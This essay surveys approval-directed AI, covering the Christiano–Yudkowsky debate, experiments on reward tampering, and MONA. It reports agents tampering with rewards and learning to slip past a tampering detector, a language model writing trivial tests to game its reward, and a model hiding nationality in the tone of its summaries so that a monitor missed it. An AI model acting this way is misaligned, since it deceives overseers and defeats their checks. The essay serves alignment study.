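An agent that maximized total future reward tampered in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. An agent that maximized only the immediate approval for each action it took tampered in 18%. Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but receives a rating for another, drawn independently from the same policy, so tampering cannot selectively raise the rating of the action that caused it. Decoupling reduced the tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent whose reward could not be altered. With a different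 learning algorithm, it cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

Uesato and colleagues also proved that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper if tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, as in Christiano's 0.2 example. They considered that assumption too strong for many real settings. In another test, they used a trained detector to penalize tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. Search got around the patch, much as Yudkowsky expected. The approval ratings were accurate by design, so none of these experiments tested the effect of honest mistakes in the ratings.

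*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing mistaken approval, because it used evaluations that missed things. The paper, from Google DeepMind, cites Christiano's 2014 post as setting out a similar aim. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training rewards the agent for the immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. Rewards from later steps don't count toward earlier actions, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that would increase its reward later.

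In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. It earned high rewards for code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code, even though both versions received the same feedback.

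In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its own summaries. In the rigged data, nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow only 70%. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. A monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

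These results support Christiano's view that judging single actions can prevent harmful plans that the overseer would never have detected. But the source of the judgment matters. The hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made. They warned that a more powerful overseer could fail in a similar way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

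Yudkowsky's lethal proposal needs only one approved action, and MONA doesn't protect against that. In the programming task, for example, a model can cheat in a single step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns a stored answer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever approves its current action. They advised developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and accepted that the method would probably rule out some brilliant strategies that no overseer could foresee.

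Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied what happens when approval is a learned, imperfect prediction. He used one of the original MONA environments, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, while MONA with perfect approval had a rate of 0% and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval also showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

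He warned that weak training might partly explain the absence of hacking, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might bring back either the intended behavior or the hacking.

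## Building the predictor and the overseer: whether goal pursuit returns inside

Building an approval-directed agent requires a predictor that can model the overseer and an overseer that can judge what the agent does. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI thought that either might need a machine with goals of its own, which is what Christiano wanted to avoid. Christiano also raised this problem in his original post on Arbital, where he asked whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it. He thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

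### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky feared that developers might create consequentialist reasoning by accident, just by training a large neural network hard enough. In this debate, the term means choosing thoughts or actions for the results they will probably bring, not the moral theory of the same name. Something can behave in much this way without making explicit plans. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of natural selection, which has no model of the world but has still produced spiders whose webs catch prey.

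Jessica Taylor wrote up her understanding of an argument about predictors from Nate Soares of MIRI. Suppose Arthur, the agent, has to predict what Hugh, the overseer, would conclude after two weeks of work on a hard problem. Simulating Hugh's brain would take far too much computation. It is more practical to work out what Hugh is trying to achieve and plan toward the same end. If Hugh would split a math problem into parts and solve each one, Arthur will probably have to do something similar. It also has to decide which thoughts are worth having, since most would waste its time. Once Arthur can do this well, it plans about as competently as Hugh, though its steps may look nothing like his.

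Taylor thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be. A predictor could be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what Hugh wants. It would do well in training, then occasionally produce a skillful plan for the wrong objective. In the extreme case, the predictor would contain a reasoner with its own goals that would predict correctly until a wrong prediction served those goals better. Taylor was not completely convinced by this argument but was trying to give the best version of it.

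Another participant asked why planning should be special, since nobody has to build an understanding of weather into a system before it can learn to predict the weather. Taylor agreed that a network could learn to plan without its builders knowing how. The remaining dispute was whether the builders had to understand planning to make the predictor safe.

The idea came up again after the original exchange. A commenter in *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argued that the best predictor of a very hard domain is likely to be a consequentialist, because such domains favor general methods and consequentialist reasoning is unusually general. In a passage quoted in *shah and yudkowsky on alignment plans*, Yudkowsky later asked whether a system that predicts scientific results has "a little goal-oriented mind inside there".

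### What to research first

Christiano restated the argument at length and called it "mostly right". He accepted that a predictor of intelligent agents offers as many opportunities for disaster as any other general AI, and that finding one by brute-force search makes matters worse because nobody understands the result. But he disagreed about what researchers should do next.

MIRI wanted a better theory of reasoning so that builders could get the planner's settings right from the start, while Christiano still expected that an agent that defers to people would correct those settings later. He granted that a philosophical surprise might do harm before then, but he saw this as a separate and less urgent problem because people could make the same mistakes without AI.

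Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky kept dismissing safety research on deep learning without engaging with the most plausible way it could lead to powerful AI, which was using reinforcement learning to teach agents how to think. Alignment was still unsolved for existing learning systems. Christiano wanted to solve it for them first and adapt the solution as new techniques appeared, because concrete systems are easier to study and work on existing techniques matters most if powerful AI comes soon. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that the worst difficulties would come with future techniques, and that existing ones might be close to impossible to align.

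Developers have since built their most capable systems from large neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning, so Christiano picked the right kind of system to study, though this does not show that anyone can align such systems.

### Approval for every thought

Christiano's remedy for hidden planning was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate performing it highly, not because it helps Arthur predict Hugh. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should lead to overall behavior he approves of. Taylor saw this as an attempt to make a system's planning look more like planning that people understand.

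In a small example from his own programming, Christiano had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labeled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then use A, use B or ask him for more examples.

Arthur can't seek approval for everything, though. Checking whether Hugh would approve of a step takes many steps, and checking those would take more, without end. Christiano answered that goal-directed programs have the same limit. A computer moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction, whatever the program is for. At the lowest level, Arthur would follow simple rules that its designers or a learning process had selected because they tend to produce approved behavior.

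Christiano admitted that his approach could not handle a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps whichever behave best. Examples of what people approve of are scarce compared with examples of what causes what. The designers also wouldn't control the inside of the winning agent, which might maximize approval in every test but not later. Humans were selected for reproduction, but they don't reliably maximize their number of offspring. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would reach human-level AI this way, but he expected developers to find individual components by similar searches. If the predictor of Hugh is one of those components, approval of Arthur's larger steps does not show what is happening inside the predictor.

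### A stronger overseer from weaker parts

Hugh also has to keep up with Arthur. An overseer slightly smarter than the agent can notice and correct its mistakes, provided the agent can't hide information, so each more capable agent needs a more capable overseer. Christiano planned to produce one through capability amplification, which combines many copies of a weaker trusted agent into a more capable system. The combined system is slow and requires a lot of computation, so developers train a new agent to do the same work quickly. They then combine copies of the new agent and repeat the process. The training step is called distillation, and the whole procedure is called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

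Christiano compared it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero can't examine every line of play, so it searches a few and trains a network to approximate the result of that search. It then searches again with the improved network, which has much the same effect as looking further ahead.

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique on LessWrong, published with Christiano's replies inserted, began with the combining step. Yudkowsky had asked what a large group of these agents would look like in practice, and Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols so well that the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese.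 The person doesn't understand the conversation and so can't influence it, even to order food they like from a Chinese restaurant. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, good people who operate the parts of a machine can't make it good if none of them understands what it is doing.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. Each agent lasts only one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the end. He did not see how any number of them could invent the method unless they were running a larger intelligence that none of them understood. If that intelligence were trained to win high approval scores from people of below-average ability, he expected it would manipulate them.

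Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a misaligned search together, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He considered it an experimental question whether people can divide hard thinking into small, safe pieces, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

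Yudkowsky also doubted that AlphaGo was a good model for amplification. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the program always has an outside standard to learn from, whereas an amplified group has only its own opinion of how well it is doing. Christiano agreed that amplification could never do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

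When Christiano offered prizes for criticisms of the approach, one commenter raised the related objection that people can't break creative work into steps for others, because they can't say where their insights come from. The commenter concluded that amplification could be safe if the pieces were small enough, or highly capable if they were not, but not both. Christiano answered that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, then so can a system amplified from a small core. The hard part is to do it without harmful optimization, and his reply doesn't show that this is possible.

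### Imitating a person and checking for "X and only X"

Yudkowsky liked imitation more than any other part of the plan. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as that person, but a machine trained to maximize the person's approval might not be, because it may find ways to win approval that the person would never want.

Yudkowsky called one version of this the "X and only X" problem. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can check that it works by running it and counting its moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. Testing that a program does X is much easier than testing that it does X and nothing else of importance. A developer who doesn't care about hidden extra behavior can therefore move faster, and Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add two years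 to a careful project.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem, since the output would have only the properties of the person's own work. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could achieve exact imitation safely. Copying a great Go player's style well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating that player. A machine that imitated a person perfectly would therefore have to be extremely capable already, and its builders would need some other reason to trust it.

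The protection an imperfect imitation offers depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber would be very unlikely to hide signals in a program. But knowing only that people can't tell the copy from a human gives no protection against anything people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. His answer had two parts. The first was informed oversight, giving the overseer enough insight into an agent's reasoning to judge its actions correctly. A smarter overseer would examine the weaker agent's work with help from a system that explains the agent's reasoning. That system might share some of the agent's internal parameters, which would give it access to much of the agent's knowledge. In the Rubik's Cube case, the overseer should be able to discover that the program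 sends signals and does not do so by accident.

The second part was reliability. Developers would look for situations where the agent is especially likely to behave badly, try to prove that it won't, or try to understand how it works well enough to see why it won't. Imperfect copies would make plenty of mistakes, but Christiano hoped to arrange things so that being dumber did not make them dangerous. He thought both problems were hard, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone convinced him that either was impossible.

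This answer is more specific than the one he had given to Yudkowsky's earlier examples of lethal proposals. It is also more demanding, because the overseer has to be smarter than the agent and able to see inside it. Producing smarter overseers depends on amplification, so if amplification failed, that would undermine informed oversight too.

### A million predictors

Yudkowsky recalled an earlier scheme for getting trustworthy imitations from machines that could not themselves be trusted. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough to include at least one whose only goal was accurate prediction. Whenever the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

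He estimated how long this might take. Suppose the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages and a hostile predictor can corrupt the final result by tampering with a billion of them. It then has to move only one millionth of its probability from honest messages to harmful ones. Each check against a real person multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1 − 1/1,000,000. After a million checks, those odds have fallen by only a factor of e, or about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about 7 million checks, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9.

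Hostile predictors could also gamble on chance events. Out of a million, about a thousand could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck, and cancelling that would take another 7 million checks, for a total of 14 million. Each check needs a person to think for a day, so that comes to about 38,000 years of human thought. Yudkowsky suspected, though he wasn't sure, that developers would need this much thought for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

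Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, removing each bad predictor would take only a constant number of samples. He gave no derivation and called the question a tricky math problem of a kind that people are good at solving. Even at ten samples each, removing a million bad predictors would take 10 million samples.

Training and running a million predictors might also make the system a million times slower than its competitors. Christiano agreed that this would be fatal. He thought even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed", while Yudkowsky might have accepted about twentyfold. Representing the predictors implicitly instead of training each one was one possible way to reduce the slowdown. But Christiano said he had offered the scheme as only one of three possibilities and had since become pessimistic about it. He now put more hope in verifying agents and making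 their reasoning transparent.

### How they left it in 2018

Yudkowsky concluded that the plan was "fundamentally just not a way" to get a powerful aligned AI without already having an aligned superintelligence, and he did not think a few more insights would fix it. He was still excited by Christiano's thinking and recommended giving him as much money as he could use. He considered it an unusual achievement to have an idea that squarely addressed any one difficulty in alignment.

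Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate and largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with his description of Christiano's views. He did not understand why Yudkowsky thought them about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He argued that most of them would also affect any other approach that used large-scale machine learning. Work on decision theory and the rest of MIRI's program looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". According to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview, many of his disagreements with MIRI were still messy and imprecise, and he thought amplification would share subproblems with other important work even if it turned out not to be the answer.

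### What each man thought later

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become far more pessimistic in public, and published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano responded that June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and more than 20 disagreements. In the comments, he said the chance of humanity losing control to AI was closer to 20% than to 99.99%.

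Several of the agreements bear on approval-direction. Christiano accepted that probably no reward function anyone could build would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize as hard as it can. He was most optimistic about a reward that "gets smarter in parallel with the agent", the old idea of strengthening the overseer in stages. He also agreed that an AI trained on examples of someone trying to be nice is more likely to predict whatever process produced the examples than to become nice. The same reasoning counts against teaching approval by example, because an agent could learn to predict Hugh's actual ratings, including his mistakes, instead of his considered judgment.

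Christiano had not changed his mind about method. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but thought they could learn a great deal from experiments before then. He called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train powerful systems by imitating human thought, because too much of that thought is hidden. Christiano believed that progress in language models had raised the chance that such systems would be competitive to about 50%, though his main plans did not depend on this.

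Some people now defend approval-direction without amplification. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modeled on the brain, is one such defense. Byrnes doubted that the amplification algorithms would ever be powerful enough to matter, but he wanted to keep the idea of having the current, unmanipulated human evaluate an agent's plans, so that a plan to brainwash that person scores badly.

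Byrnes saw something similar in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval but does not want to get it by tricking him, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by the plan. If brains can work this way, Byrnes argued, the approach is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

Byrnes did not claim to know how to build such an AI. It would need a learned stand-in for its overseer, because even one person considers several plans a second, and the stand-in might diverge from the real person. The stand-in would also have to judge plans involving technology the real person had never heard of. When a commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good, Byrnes replied that he had no plan for technical alignment. His human example shows that imagined approval can guide a capable mind, but it makes no progress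 beyond Yudkowsky and Christiano on the problem of predicting Hugh.

Christiano's public warnings have become much more urgent. Opening his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

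His estimates from 2022 and 2026 cover different periods, so they don't show how much his overall estimate of the risk has changed, but they do show that he now expects the danger much sooner. The warning is also not a retraction of approval-direction. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in Toronto, Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton described training on human ratings as a temporary fix, because it rewards a system for scoring well and not for helping people. Christiano helped invent that method, but it differs from the design he proposed in 2014 because it rates a system's answers and leaves its internal decisions unsupervised. His early warning about agents that win approval only in tests applies directly to this method.

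He is nonetheless less hopeful about the available methods than he sounded in 2018. According to Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve. People would then have to judge whether an AI's solution is sound. In 2022 Christiano argued that checking such work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field, while Yudkowsky doubted that humans could check the proposals that mattered most.
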